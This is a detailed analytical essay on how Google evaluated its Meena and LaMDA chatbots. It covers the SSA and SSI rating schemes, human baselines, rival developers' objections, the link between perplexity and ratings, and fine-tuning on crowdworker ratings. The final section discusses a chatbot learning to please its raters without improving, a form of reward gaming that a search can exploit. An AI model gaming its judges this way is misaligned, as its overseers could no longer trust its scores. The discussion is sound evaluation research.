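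The jump from 80% to 94% is an extreme case, because it treats every reply as equally debatable. In a real test, many replies are plainly fine or plainly nonsense. Suppose instead that three quarters of the replies get a yes from each rater 90% of the time, and the rest get one only 10% of the time. The score would then be 70% with single labels and 75% with majority votes of five raters.

XiaoIce's specificity score may show the effect in real data. Assuming again that agreement means the share of pairs that agree, the agreement figures imply that about 20% of the individual labels were yes, while the majority vote gave 17%. The difference is in the expected direction.

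If the crowdworkers' chats did rest on single labels, majority voting would have favoured people over Meena. Voting would tend to raise both human components, which are above 50%, and could alone account for a few points of the 7-point gap between Meena (full) and people. It would tend to lower XiaoIce's score, because both of its components are below 50%. For Mitsuku, voting would tend to raise one component (72%) and lower the other (40%), so the effects would partly cancel.

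Some raters had also taken part in the conversations they rated, while others only read the transcripts. Someone who has just chatted with a bot knows what they meant by each message, and may be tired of the bot by the end. Neither is true of an outsider. Google could have measured the difference by having five outsiders rate some of the crowdworkers' chats with Meena, but Adiwardana and colleagues report no such check.

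The researchers don't say whether the volunteers' chats with Meena (full) contributed to its top score of 79%. Google published samples of these chats with the 79% printed above them, but the researchers say elsewhere that Meena went through the same crowdsourced setup as DialoGPT and Cleverbot.

### Unequal conditions for the chatbots

The team at Pandorabots, which runs Mitsuku, told the researchers that the website version they had tested was not the one that had competed for the Loebner Prize. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that a version optimised for human-likeness might have scored better. Mitsuku and XiaoIce also sent pictures, which volunteers sometimes described. In one chat, Mitsuku displayed a very long encyclopedia article about Beyoncé, and the transcript contains only a note saying so. The five outside raters had to judge such replies without seeing what the volunteer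 saw.

Volunteers could restart Mitsuku by reloading the page, but XiaoIce offered no clear way to make it forget the previous conversation. Most of the 29 volunteers also shared one account on Weibo, a Chinese social media service. XiaoIce reportedly builds a profile of each user to personalise its replies, so it may have treated these volunteers as one person. The researchers noticed that it still greeted volunteers properly at the start of each conversation, but they cannot say how much the shared account affected its score. They add that Meena arguably has an advantage in this comparison because XiaoIce's makers designed it for long-term engagement.

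Google had the DialoGPT model but not the program its developers used to choose replies, so the researchers wrote their own from the published description. At each step it picks the next token at random from the ten most probable. They could not reproduce an optional final stage that re-ranks candidate replies, because it needs a second model that the developers had not released. That stage uses a method from Li and colleagues' work on penalising vague replies such as "I don't know", so DialoGPT might well have scored higher on specificity with it. Google did, however, choose the version of DialoGPT that it found better in longer conversations. It first tried a version with 345 million parameters, for which the developers had reported the best single-turn results, but found it noticeably worse than the larger one.

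Volunteers also talked differently to a chatbot than to a person. They asked Mitsuku what number comes after ten and how consciousness emerges. When they talked to each other, knowing they were talking to a human, they discussed the rain, a hike and their holiday plans. It is easier to say something sensible about a hike than about the origin of consciousness, so the human score partly reflects easier conversations.

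Most of these differences probably lowered the other chatbots' scores, but they don't seem large enough to overturn Meena's lead. Cleverbot is the cleanest comparison, because Google connected to it directly and used the same crowdsourced setup as for Meena. Even Meena (base) beat it by 16 points in free conversation, and by 28 on the fixed openings, where every chatbot answered the same messages. The order of the lower-ranked chatbots is less certain. Mitsuku scored 8 points higher than DialoGPT, but the two were rated by different people, their votes may have been counted differently, and the version of DialoGPT tested was incomplete.

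### The human score

The human score of 86% comes from 100 conversations among 21 Google volunteers, who each took part in nine or ten on average. Adiwardana and colleagues write of "an average human", but they chose the volunteers arbitrarily from one company, and a few people who often gave vague replies such as "cool" could have changed the result. On the fixed openings, where crowdworkers wrote the human replies, 94% were sensible and 69% were specific, for an SSA of 82%. The human benchmark therefore differed by 4 points between two types of test taken by different people.

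Adiwardana and colleagues in one place call the human figures "upperbound" estimates, which is misleading because the formula allows a chatbot to score higher. People had an SSA of 86%, 14 points short of perfect. The 3% of their replies that made no sense accounted for 1.5 of those points, and the 25% that did not count as specific accounted for the other 12.5. A chatbot with 95% sensible replies and 80% specific ones would score 87.5%, higher than people, even though it made sense less often.

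A generic reply from a person is not necessarily a failure either. The researchers explain that people sometimes run out of ideas, interest or knowledge. People also have no reason to fill every message with detail, and Google did not ask its volunteers to be as specific as possible. One published conversation ends with one person saying that they are going to Diablo for a whole day's hike, and the other replying "nice! sounds fun!" Raters might well mark that reply as generic, but few people would think it needed more detail.

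A chatbot that scored above 86% would therefore have given sensible, specific replies more often than these volunteers did, but it would not necessarily converse better than people. For the same reason, dividing Meena's 79% by 86% to get 92% does not measure how close it came to human conversation. Zero is also a poor starting point for that calculation, because GenericBot gets 35% on the fixed openings by repeating two phrases.

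### Objections from rival developers

The Register (2020) reported the results under the heading "Google wins at Google-invented score system" and advised readers to be very skeptical of them. Steve Worswick, Mitsuku's creator, seems to have made much the same complaint on the forum where infurl and LOCKSUIT were posting. A member called squarebear, who signed his posts with Mitsuku's web address and whom another member called Steve, wrote that forum regulars usually laughed off people who invented a measurement, declared themselves the winner and let nobody talk to their chatbot. He objected that nobody could check the result, though he fully expected Google to build something better than Mitsuku, given its resources.

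Worswick repeated the point to the BBC later that year (Wakefield, 2020, *Streaming online*). By then Mitsuku had been renamed Kuki, and Pandorabots was running it against Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot in a two-week public contest. In VentureBeat's *Pandorabots Bot Battle highlights lack of industrywide metrics for open domain AI*, Pandorabots argues that it is unfair for developers to declare themselves the winners on a metric they created. Facebook had already published its own evaluation method, on which BlenderBot beat Meena. Pandorabots' chief executive, Lauren Kunze, called for a competition open to anyone, with rules agreed by all sides. Google did not respond to VentureBeat's questions about the criticism.

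Pandorabots had some input into Google's study. Adiwardana and colleagues thank Kunze and Worswick for comments on drafts, and they passed on the company's warning about the website version. Pandorabots' own contest also shows how hard it is to arrange a fair comparison. Kuki won 79% of the votes, but against a small version of BlenderBot, because running the large one would have cost $20,000. Facebook had not taken part and told the BBC that it was unclear which version Pandorabots had used.

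The objection that outsiders lacked access to Meena is harder to answer than the objection that Google invented the score. Other researchers could put SSA's two questions to their own raters, and they could relabel the transcripts Google published of volunteers' chats with Meena, Mitsuku and XiaoIce. But nobody outside Google could choose what to say to Meena, so they could not test how it would handle a different conversation.

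## How closely does SSA track perplexity?

Across eight versions of Meena, SSA rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts human text, is much easier to obtain than SSA, so a dependable link between the two would save developers a lot of work. But changing how Meena chose its replies raised its SSA from 72% to 79% without changing its perplexity, so perplexity alone doesn't determine SSA.

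### Eight versions of one chatbot

Adiwardana and colleagues trained every version on the same social media conversations. They varied the number of training steps, the number of layers (the network's stages of processing), and the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that determine which earlier tokens matter for the next one). Some versions used the regular Transformer, the standard design for language models. Others used the Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search for designs with lower perplexity. After 738,000 training steps, the largest Evolved Transformer had a perplexity of 10.2, and the largest regular Transformer had a perplexity of 10.7.

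Some versions also learned by distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that another trained model gives to every possible next token. Plausible alternatives to the actual next token therefore get some credit, whereas ordinary training counts them as wrong.

Adiwardana and Luong report eight versions. Each version generated 20 candidate replies at random and sent the one with the highest probability. Crowdworkers then judged the replies, both to the fixed openings and in free conversation. The table shows how closely the human scores followed perplexity.

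| Human score | Setting | R² with perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | Fixed openings | 0.93 |
| Specificity | Fixed openings | 0.94 |
| SSA | Fixed openings | 0.94 |
| SSA | Free conversation | 0.93 |

To calculate $R^2$, the researchers first fit the straight line that best predicts SSA from perplexity. If version $i$ has an SSA of $y_i$, the line predicts $\hat{y}_i$, and the average over all versions is $\bar{y}$, then

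$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means that every version lies on the line, and 0 means that the line predicts no better than the average. An $R^2$ of 0.93 leaves 7% of the variance unexplained, so the typical miss is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the scores (the square root of 0.07 is 0.26). The 0.93 is the square of a correlation coefficient, although Adiwardana and Luong call it the coefficient itself. The correlation is about −0.96, negative because lower perplexity went with higher SSA.

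The result for specificity is more surprising. Neural chatbots often replied "I don't know", and developers had tried to fix this by adding components that controlled how specific a reply was, which sometimes made replies less plausible. Meena's specificity improved along with its perplexity, without such a component. However, the two results in the table are not independent, because a reply that makes no sense cannot count as specific. A version that makes sense more often will therefore usually gain some specificity too.

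Adiwardana and colleagues also noticed that versions with higher perplexity often contradicted themselves within a single message, as in "I like pizza, but I don't like it". The version with the lowest perplexity did this far less.

### How much eight versions can show

The $R^2$ of 0.93 is imprecise because it comes from only eight versions of Meena. Treating those versions as a random sample of the ones Google might have trained gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.99. Even 0.66 would be a strong relationship, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

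Adiwardana and colleagues contrast the correlation between perplexity and SSA with earlier findings that BLEU and similar metrics correlate poorly with human ratings. The comparison is not quite fair. Liu and colleagues had asked whether BLEU could predict the rating of a single reply, whereas the Meena result concerns averages over hundreds or thousands of replies, which are much easier to predict. Adiwardana and colleagues do not report how well BLEU would have ranked the same eight versions.

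$R^2$ also depends on how different the versions are. Suppose that the line's predictions typically miss by 3 points. If the predicted scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, $R^2$ is

$$\frac{11^2}{11^2 + 3^2} \approx 0.93$$

If the predicted scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, $R^2$ drops to 0.5, although the line is as accurate as before. A high $R^2$ across a wide range of versions is therefore less useful to a developer choosing between two similar ones. With errors of 3 points, a version predicted to score 2 points higher than another will actually be better only about two times in three.

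The two kinds of test gave nearly the same results, which the researchers take as a sign that the fixed openings had not biased the results. That seems right, but both tests used versions of Meena with one method of choosing replies. They show that, among these versions, those that predicted human text better also tended to give replies that people rated higher.

The abstract of the Meena paper suggests that better perplexity alone might be enough to reach human-level SSA, 86%. Later in the paper, the researchers write more cautiously that it is unclear whether the trend will continue at lower perplexities. One good reason for doubt is that people answer the same message in many different ways, so no model can predict every token of a reply, and perplexity has a floor above its theoretical minimum of 1. Nobody knows where that floor is, or whether a chatbot would reach 86% before hitting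 it. The trend must also flatten eventually, because SSA cannot exceed 100%.

### Better replies at the same perplexity

The Meena paper contains the best evidence that perplexity alone doesn't determine SSA. A trained model only supplies probabilities for the next token, and developers still have to decide how to turn these into a reply, a step called decoding. The choice of decoding method affects SSA but not perplexity.

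Meena uses a method that the researchers call sample-and-rank. It draws $N$ complete replies independently, choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and then sends the reply with the highest probability. Before drawing, developers can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, $T$. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the probability of drawing that token is

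$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, these become 63%, 29% and 8% at Meena's usual setting of 0.88, and 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5. Low temperatures favour common words such as articles and prepositions, which are safe but make replies less specific. High temperatures make rarer words more likely, including the names of relevant people and places, but also cause more mistakes.

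The formula also shows that perplexity can change while the replies stay the same. Suppose a developer doubles all of a model's raw scores. Its probabilities become more extreme, and its perplexity will generally change. But if the developer also doubles the temperature, $z_i/T$ is the same as before. As long as the chatbot also uses these adjusted probabilities to rank the candidates, its replies will be as good as they were. Lowering perplexity therefore doesn't necessarily make replies better. In Meena's case, improvements such as more training probably both lowered perplexity and made the replies better.

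Replies can also change while perplexity stays the same. Adiwardana and colleagues asked the same network, with a perplexity of 10.2, "Why do you like the ocean?" using both sample-and-rank and beam search. Beam search builds several replies at once, keeping only the most probable partial replies at each step. Its top ten replies were all variations on either "Why don't you like the ocean?" or "I don't like the ocean, I love it." The random samples included a reply about loving snorkelling and having moved to Hawaii to study marine biology, and another about growing up in the desert and being amazed by the waves. The comparison covers one question, which the researchers describe as arbitrary, and they did not publish SSA scores for beam search.

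They did measure what happened when they varied sample-and-rank. One variation used top-k sampling, in which the model chooses only from the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, with $k$ set to 40 and the temperature set to 1. This excludes the thousands of very unlikely tokens whose small probabilities add up. Every row of the table uses the same trained network.

| How Meena chose its replies | SSA |
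|---|---|
| 1 candidate | about 10 points lower than with 20 candidates |
| 20 candidates, any token, temperature 0.88 | 72% |
| 20 candidates, top 40 tokens, temperature 1 | 74% |
| The same, plus a repetition rule and a safety filter | 79% |

Ranking produced the largest gain, about 10 points on the fixed openings. A chatbot that draws only one candidate has to send it, even if one unlucky token has spoiled the reply, but with 20 candidates it can usually find something better.

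Raising the number of candidates from 20 to 400 lowered sensibleness and improved specificity only slightly. The researchers don't explain why, but a larger sample is more likely to contain the sort of highly probable reply that beam search looks for. Such a reply can be both dull and nonsensical, as in "I don't like the ocean, I love the ocean." Probability seems useful for rejecting bad candidates but unreliable for picking the best one, and the researchers suggest looking for other ways to rank them.

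The gain from top-k sampling, from 72% to 74%, is only one to two times the standard deviation between repeated tests, so it could have appeared by chance in either the test with fixed openings or the one with free conversation. It appeared in both, which makes it somewhat more convincing.

The final increase, from 74% to 79%, applies only to free conversation and combines the effects of the repetition rule and the safety filter, which Google added because it planned to publish the conversations. Google did not report a score with the rule alone, but the rule probably accounts for most of the increase, because Meena (base) often repeated itself. Perplexity could not have revealed this problem, because it is computed by having the model predict the next human message in conversations between people, so the model never has to continue from its own earlier replies.

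In total, changes to decoding and filtering raised the same network's SSA from the low 60s to 79%. The researchers argue that low perplexity makes this possible, because a model that predicts well can sample at a high temperature without producing nonsense. That is plausible, and it would mean that perplexity and decoding both matter. But they report the correlation for only one decoding method, so it is unclear whether a different method would have put the eight versions on such a straight line, or even in the same order.

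### Evidence from other chatbots

Smith, Hsu and colleagues at Facebook made a more general version of this argument in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022). They point out that perplexity never evaluates the replies a chatbot generates, so developers can dramatically change human ratings by changing how a model generates text, with little or no change in its perplexity. They cite the Meena paper, among others, for this.

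They also write that perplexity has not always correlated with human judgment, and cite a 2018 chatbot competition that Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*. Each chatbot received a short invented persona, such as someone who likes to ski and hates Mexican food, and had to get to know a crowdworker who also had a persona. The crowdworker then rated how much they had enjoyed the conversation, from 1 to 4. The organisers collected 100 ratings for each of the six finalists. For chatbots that assign probabilities to text, they also computed perplexity on conversations the teams had not seen.

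| Team | Perplexity | Enjoyment (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | not listed | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | not listed | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | 1.60 |

Hugging Face had by far the lowest listed perplexity of any team in the competition but came second with the crowdworkers. The organisers list no perplexity for the winner, Lost in Conversation, which weakens this result as evidence against perplexity. Lost in Conversation did worse than Hugging Face on the two other automatic measures. On one of them, picking the real next message out of 20, Hugging Face's program was right 80.7% of the time and Lost in Conversation's 17.1%.

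Only four finalists have both a perplexity and a human rating. Of these, the one with the lowest perplexity had the highest rating, and the one with the highest perplexity had the lowest. Of the other two, the one with the higher perplexity was rated higher, but their perplexities differ by less than one point. If anything, these four results weakly support a correlation between low perplexity and high ratings. Dinan and colleagues say the competition produced too little data to measure the correlation in depth.

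After the Hugging Face chatbot lost to Lost in Conversation, Dinan and colleagues had two annotators rate a sample of both teams' conversations without knowing which chatbot was which. Both preferred Lost in Conversation, as the crowdworkers had, and they often complained that the Hugging Face chatbot asked too many questions. It began a message with a question word 107 times in its 100 conversations, compared with 12 times for people. A question is often a likely next message, so a model can predict human conversation well and still ask far too many questions when it generates its own messages.

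Dinan and colleagues observe that a model with randomly set parameters scores terribly on every automatic metric, including perplexity, and that training it to improve any of them will also improve its human ratings. They think it is harder to tell similar models apart with these metrics. This fits the Meena result quite well, since the eight versions differed in size and training, perhaps enough for perplexity to rank them.

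A later study at Apple, *Low-Resource Adaptation of Open-Domain Generative Chatbots* (2021), measured both perplexity and SSA on one collection of conversations about films. Gerhard-Young, Anantha and colleagues wanted a chatbot small enough to run on a phone. They compared two versions of their chatbot, LED, with two sizes of Facebook's BlenderBot.

| Chatbot | Parameters | Perplexity | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
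| BlenderBot | 90 million | 33.51 | 78% |
| LED, without rewritten questions | 186 million | 18.49 | 84% |
| LED, with rewritten questions | 276 million | 16.44 | 86% |
| BlenderBot | 2.7 billion | 15.62 | 87% |

The systems rank in the same order on both measures. The larger LED has an extra component that rewrites a question such as "Who is the artist?" to name the song, so these systems differ from one another more than Google's did. But there are only four, and they are related, because LED's reply generator was adapted from the small BlenderBot.

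The SSA scores are also not comparable with Google's. The small BlenderBot scored 73% for sensibleness and 83% for specificity, and the other three chatbots also scored higher for specificity. That cannot happen under Google's rule, which counts every nonsensical reply as not specific, so Apple's researchers must have calculated specificity differently.

Perplexity figures from Gerhard-Young and colleagues show why comparisons across datasets don't work. The small BlenderBot scored 33.51 on the film conversations but 11.34 on the persona conversations from ConvAI2. It had trained on data like ConvAI2's, while the film questions were new to it, so the higher perplexity doesn't mean it was three times worse at conversation. Gerhard-Young and colleagues also describe Google as having shown a strong correlation "among numerous state-of-the-art chatbots", although Google's eight data points were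 all versions of Meena.

### Chatbots with a second stage of training

Meena learned only to predict conversation. Developers of more recent chatbots usually also start by pre-training a model on a large body of text, but then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This creates a new problem for using perplexity to judge chatbots, because developers usually measure it on the pre-trained model, while users talk only to the tuned one.

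Among models of the same size, perplexity can be a poor predictor of performance after fine-tuning. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model by changing its training data and what it had to predict. They fine-tuned each variant on several kinds of task and checked, for all 1,225 pairs, whether the variant with lower perplexity did better afterwards. It did so in 33% of pairs for commonsense reasoning, 38% for answering questions from retrieved documents and 35% for answering them from memory, all below the 50% expected by chance.

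The pre-training tasks may be part of the explanation. Some variants were trained to fill in missing stretches of text, whereas ordinary perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on missing stretches, the model with lower perplexity was the better one in 61% to 70% of pairs. They also note that ordinary perplexity predicts performance well when models differ in size, so their result doesn't contradict Google's. It suggests that perplexity works best for comparing smaller or less trained models with larger or better trained ones, and that it can fail badly when developers change the kind of training.

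More pre-training doesn't always help either. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers attribute this to the model's parameters becoming more sensitive to any later change. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), models with very different perplexities after pre-training scored similarly on a set of language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning.

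Instruction tuning also changes what perplexity on human text means. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), pre-trained models assign similar perplexity to human replies and their own, while instruction-tuned models assign very low perplexity to their own replies and much higher perplexity to human ones. Meena was both trained and tested on predicting what a person would say next. Instruction tuning gives a chatbot a different target, and people may well prefer an answer that few humans would have typed. *FineInstructions* (2026), which pre-trains models entirely on pairs of instructions and answers, does not report perplexity for this reason. The paper concedes that ordinary pre-training would probably beat its method on perplexity, but its goal is useful responses.

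Most of this newer evidence comes from benchmark tasks with known answers, so it only indirectly shows which chatbot's conversation people would rate higher. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) does use human ratings, which are pairwise comparisons of four Llama 2 Chat models that Meta had tuned for conversation. But it tests whether benchmark scores can predict those ratings, and doesn't test whether perplexity before tuning could.

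## Why did LaMDA add interestingness, and how did the ratings become training data?

Google added a third question for LaMDA, whether a reply was interesting, because a reply can make sense and fit its context while saying very little. Google had used Meena's ratings only to measure the chatbot's quality, but it trained LaMDA to predict the ratings and used those predictions to choose its replies. Fine-tuning with these ratings raised the quality scores much more than making the model nearly 70 times larger did.

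### Sensible, specific and shallow

Thoppilan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "How do I throw a ball?" One reply says to pick the ball up and then throw it. This gets full marks under SSA because it makes sense and is specific to the question. A clearly better reply explains how to hold the ball firmly in both hands, swing your arm down and up again, extend your elbow and let go, but it gets the same score. As chatbots improve, more of their replies get full marks, and SSA can't rank those replies against each other.

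Google was already working on interestingness when it announced LaMDA in May 2021. According to SiliconANGLE (2021), the next step was to add more insightful, unexpected and witty responses. The same three adjectives appear in the rater instructions. Raters should mark a reply as interesting if it is insightful, unexpected or witty, or if it would probably catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity. They should mark it as not interesting if it is monotonous and predictable, or if they are unsure.

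This definition doesn't fit the ball example very well. Careful instructions for throwing a ball are useful but hardly witty or unexpected, and a rater might not find them insightful either. A surprising joke, however, could pass without being any deeper than the first reply. The question seems to measure how lively a reply is at least as much as how satisfying it is. Thoppilan and colleagues distinguish interestingness from the ability to keep a user talking, which they were not trying to maximise.

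Adding a question about interestingness also seems to go against the pilot studies for SSA, which led Adiwardana and colleagues to reject further questions as uninformative or too subjective. Whether a reply is interesting is surely more subjective than whether it makes sense. Thoppilan and colleagues publish no agreement figures for LaMDA's ratings and acknowledge that they did not examine patterns of disagreement, so nobody outside Google can tell how consistent the interestingness labels are. But a question that added little in 2020 could still be useful for a better chatbot, whose replies are usually rated sensible and specific.

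### Three questions in a row

Raters answered each question with "yes", "no" or "maybe", and only "yes" counted in a reply's favour. If a rater answered "no" or "maybe" to one question, Google did not collect that rater's answers to the later questions and treated them as "no". Interestingness also required at least three "yes" votes out of five, so a reply with two "yes" votes and three "maybe" votes counted as not interesting.

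SSI, LaMDA's overall quality score, is the average of the three percentages. If $S$, $P$ and $I$ are the percentages of replies that pass on sensibleness, specificity and interestingness, then

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{S + P + I}{3}, \qquad I \le P \le S$$

Each reply gets one of four scores: 0 if it makes no sense, 1/3 if it is only sensible, 2/3 if it is also specific, and 1 if it is sensible, specific and interesting. SSI is the mean of these scores. It is never higher than SSA for the same replies, and usually much lower. A chatbot whose replies were always sensible and specific but never interesting would have an SSA of 100% and an SSI of 67%.

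### How LaMDA learned to predict the ratings

To collect training data, Google asked crowdworkers to chat with LaMDA about any topic for 14 to 30 turns, and had other crowdworkers rate its replies. This produced 6,400 conversations. Thoppilan and colleagues give their total length as 121,000 turns in the text but 61,000 in a summary table. The table's figure can't be the full count, because 6,400 conversations of at least 14 turns add up to at least 89,600. The 121,000 probably includes both speakers, and the 61,000 only LaMDA's replies, which were the turns that needed labels.

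Google pre-trained LaMDA on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text, then fine-tuned it on the ratings. Each rating became a short text containing the conversation so far, the reply, the name of a quality, and a 1 or 0. For example, "not much" as a reply to "What's up?" gets a 1 for sensible and a 0 for interesting. Training penalised errors only in the final 1 or 0, so the model learned to judge these replies without learning to imitate them.

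To judge a new reply, the system adds the name of a quality after it and computes the probability that the next token is a 1. Thoppilan and colleagues call a model used in this way a discriminator. Because LaMDA is both the chatbot and the discriminator, it has already processed the conversation by the time it judges a reply, so each judgment takes only a few more tokens.

### How the predictions choose a reply

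Before fine-tuning, LaMDA chose replies much as Meena did. It drew 16 candidates at random and sent the one with the best score, based on probability and length. Probability had proved unreliable for choosing the best of Meena's candidates.

The fine-tuned LaMDA ranks candidates by how it expects people to rate them. It first discards any whose predicted safety is below a threshold. It then calculates a score for each remaining candidate and sends the one with the highest:

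$$\text{score} = 3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

The triple weight on sensibleness can change which reply ranks first. Suppose two candidates pass the safety filter. Candidate A is cautious and almost certainly makes sense, while candidate B is livelier but less likely to make sense.

| Candidate | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | LaMDA's score | Score with equal weights |
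|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3.35 | 1.45 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 3.25 | 1.85 |

LaMDA would send A, but with equal weights it would send B. The choice switches from B to A when the weight on sensibleness rises above 2.6. B's predicted probability of being specific is higher than its probability of being sensible, even though a reply that makes no sense can't count as specific. This can happen because LaMDA predicts each rating separately, and the published method has no step that makes the predictions consistent. Lowering B's probability of being specific to 0.70 would not change which candidate wins under either set of weights.

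These weights favor safe replies more than LaMDA's own quality score, SSI, does. A reply that is certain to be sensible but generic gets 3 of the 5 available points (60%), compared with half under SSA and a third under SSI. A detailed reply that is specific whenever it makes sense, but never interesting, scores higher under LaMDA's formula only if it is more than three quarters as likely to make sense as the generic one. Under SSA, it only has to be more than half as likely.

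Thoppilan and colleagues say they chose the triple weight on sensibleness because it worked well for all metrics, but they don't publish results for other weights. SSI weights the three qualities equally, so if LaMDA's predictions were perfect, ranking with equal weights would give the highest possible SSI for any set of candidates. The extra weight could still help if LaMDA predicted sensibleness more accurately than the other two qualities, which is plausible because Meena's raters had agreed more about sensibleness than about specificity. Or the developers may have wanted to give more weight to avoiding nonsense than SSI does.

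### Filtering the training text

Ranking can only pick from the candidates that LaMDA generates, so Google also used the predictions to improve the candidates. It took 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, had LaMDA's discriminators score them for quality and safety, and kept 800,000, or 32%. It then fine-tuned LaMDA to generate replies like these. Thoppilan and colleagues write on Google's research blog that this was meant to increase the share of high-quality candidates.

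About 61,000 rated replies helped select a training set of 800,000 turns that nobody had to label by hand. The turns came from public dialogue, so people presumably wrote most of them. LaMDA was therefore learning to imitate human messages that it predicted raters would score highly.

Fine-tuning the largest model took 36 hours on 64 chips. Pre-training it took 57.7 days on 1,024 chips, or about 600 times as much chip time. Thoppilan and colleagues report that all their human-annotated data, including the data for safety and factual accuracy, amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data, but they describe collecting it as expensive, slow and complex.

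### What the ratings improved

Google tested three sizes of model on the MTB's 1,477 fixed openings. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed each question, and SSI is the average of the three percentages. Google also trained the finished LaMDA to look up facts with a search tool, a calculator and a translator.

| Version | Parameters | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
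| Pre-training only | 2 billion | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 44.6 |
| Pre-training only | 8 billion | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 45.6 |
| Pre-training only | 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuned for quality and safety | 137 billion | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 64.4 |
| LaMDA (all fine-tuning) | 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 60.0 |
| LaMDA (all fine-tuning) | 8 billion | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 62.5 |
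| LaMDA (all fine-tuning) | 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 65.7 |

Without fine-tuning, the largest model had an SSI only 4 points higher than the smallest. Fine-tuning the largest model for quality and safety added almost 16 points. Even the smallest fine-tuned model beat the largest untuned one on all three questions, with a 25-point lead on specificity.

Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that a model without fine-tuning might need to be several orders of magnitude larger than 137 billion parameters to match LaMDA's 92.3% for sensibleness. A rough calculation supports this estimate. Going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised sensibleness by 3.6 points, or about 2 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 12 points would take about six more tenfold increases, or a million times as many parameters. Three models are far too few to support such a long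 extrapolation, but scaling alone was clearly a poor way to make these replies more sensible.

The second round of fine-tuning, which taught LaMDA to look up facts, made little difference to quality. Interestingness rose from 23.2% to 25.7%, and sensibleness fell by half a point. With 1,477 replies, each interestingness score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 2.5-point rise could easily be due to chance.

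It is more revealing to see how the largest model's replies moved between the four levels.

| Share of replies (137 billion parameters) | No sense | Sensible only | Also specific | Also interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 19.8% | 30.4% | 34.0% | 15.8% |
| LaMDA (all fine-tuning) | 7.7% | 13.3% | 53.3% | 25.7% |

Fine-tuning mostly turned nonsensical and generic replies into specific ones. In the largest model, interestingness rose by 10 points, but the share of specific replies that were interesting barely changed, from 32% to 33%. Nearly all of the gain came from more replies being specific, which a reply must be to count as interesting. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have done little to improve replies like the one in the ball example, which are already specific but dull. In the smallest model, the share of specific replies that were interesting rose from 23% to 31%.

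Thoppilan and colleagues report the combined effect of choosing replies by predicted rating and training on the filtered dialogue, but don't test either one alone, so it is unclear which helped more.

These scores also can't be compared reliably with Meena's, even though the openings were the same. The largest model without fine-tuning has an SSA of 65%, compared with 72% for Meena (base), which had about a fiftieth as many parameters. The larger model may have been worse at chatting, because only half of its pre-training data came from dialogue, while all of Meena's did. Its raters may also have been stricter. The finished LaMDA's SSA is 86%, above the 82% that people scored on these openings in 2020, but this doesn't show that it had overtaken them, because the two groups of raters may have differed in strictness.

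### The human baseline

To get a new human score to compare with LaMDA's, Google asked crowdworkers to reply to a random sample of the test openings. Unlike the volunteers who had chatted with one another for the Meena study, these workers were told to be safe, sensible, specific, interesting, factually grounded and informative, and to use a search tool or other tools where necessary. Other people then rated the replies, and the majority decided each rating, as with LaMDA's replies.

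LaMDA came close to the crowdworkers on several measures and beat them on interestingness. The human scores appear only in charts, but LaMDA scored 25.7%, so raters must have found a smaller share of the human replies interesting.

Thoppilan and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers' replies may be a weak baseline, because the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write especially good ones. Very interesting replies are hard to write for a small payment, and what one crowdworker writes may not interest another. The crowdworkers also had to add a single message to a stranger's conversation, on a topic they had not chosen. LaMDA's result shows that it could be more interesting than people doing a small paid task, which is a much weaker claim than being more interesting than people talking about something they care about.

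### Can a chatbot learn to please its raters?

LaMDA's developers trained it on raters' answers to three questions and then tested it with the same questions. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because LaMDA may learn what makes raters say "yes" without becoming better to talk to. This worry is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

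Any learned judge makes mistakes, and choosing the candidate with the highest predicted rating favors replies that the judge overrates. If a predicted score is a reply's true quality plus random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average only half of a reply's apparent advantage is real. Random errors like these make the gains smaller than they look but don't make replies worse. However, if the judge consistently overrates certain kinds of bad reply, a search through enough candidates will find them.

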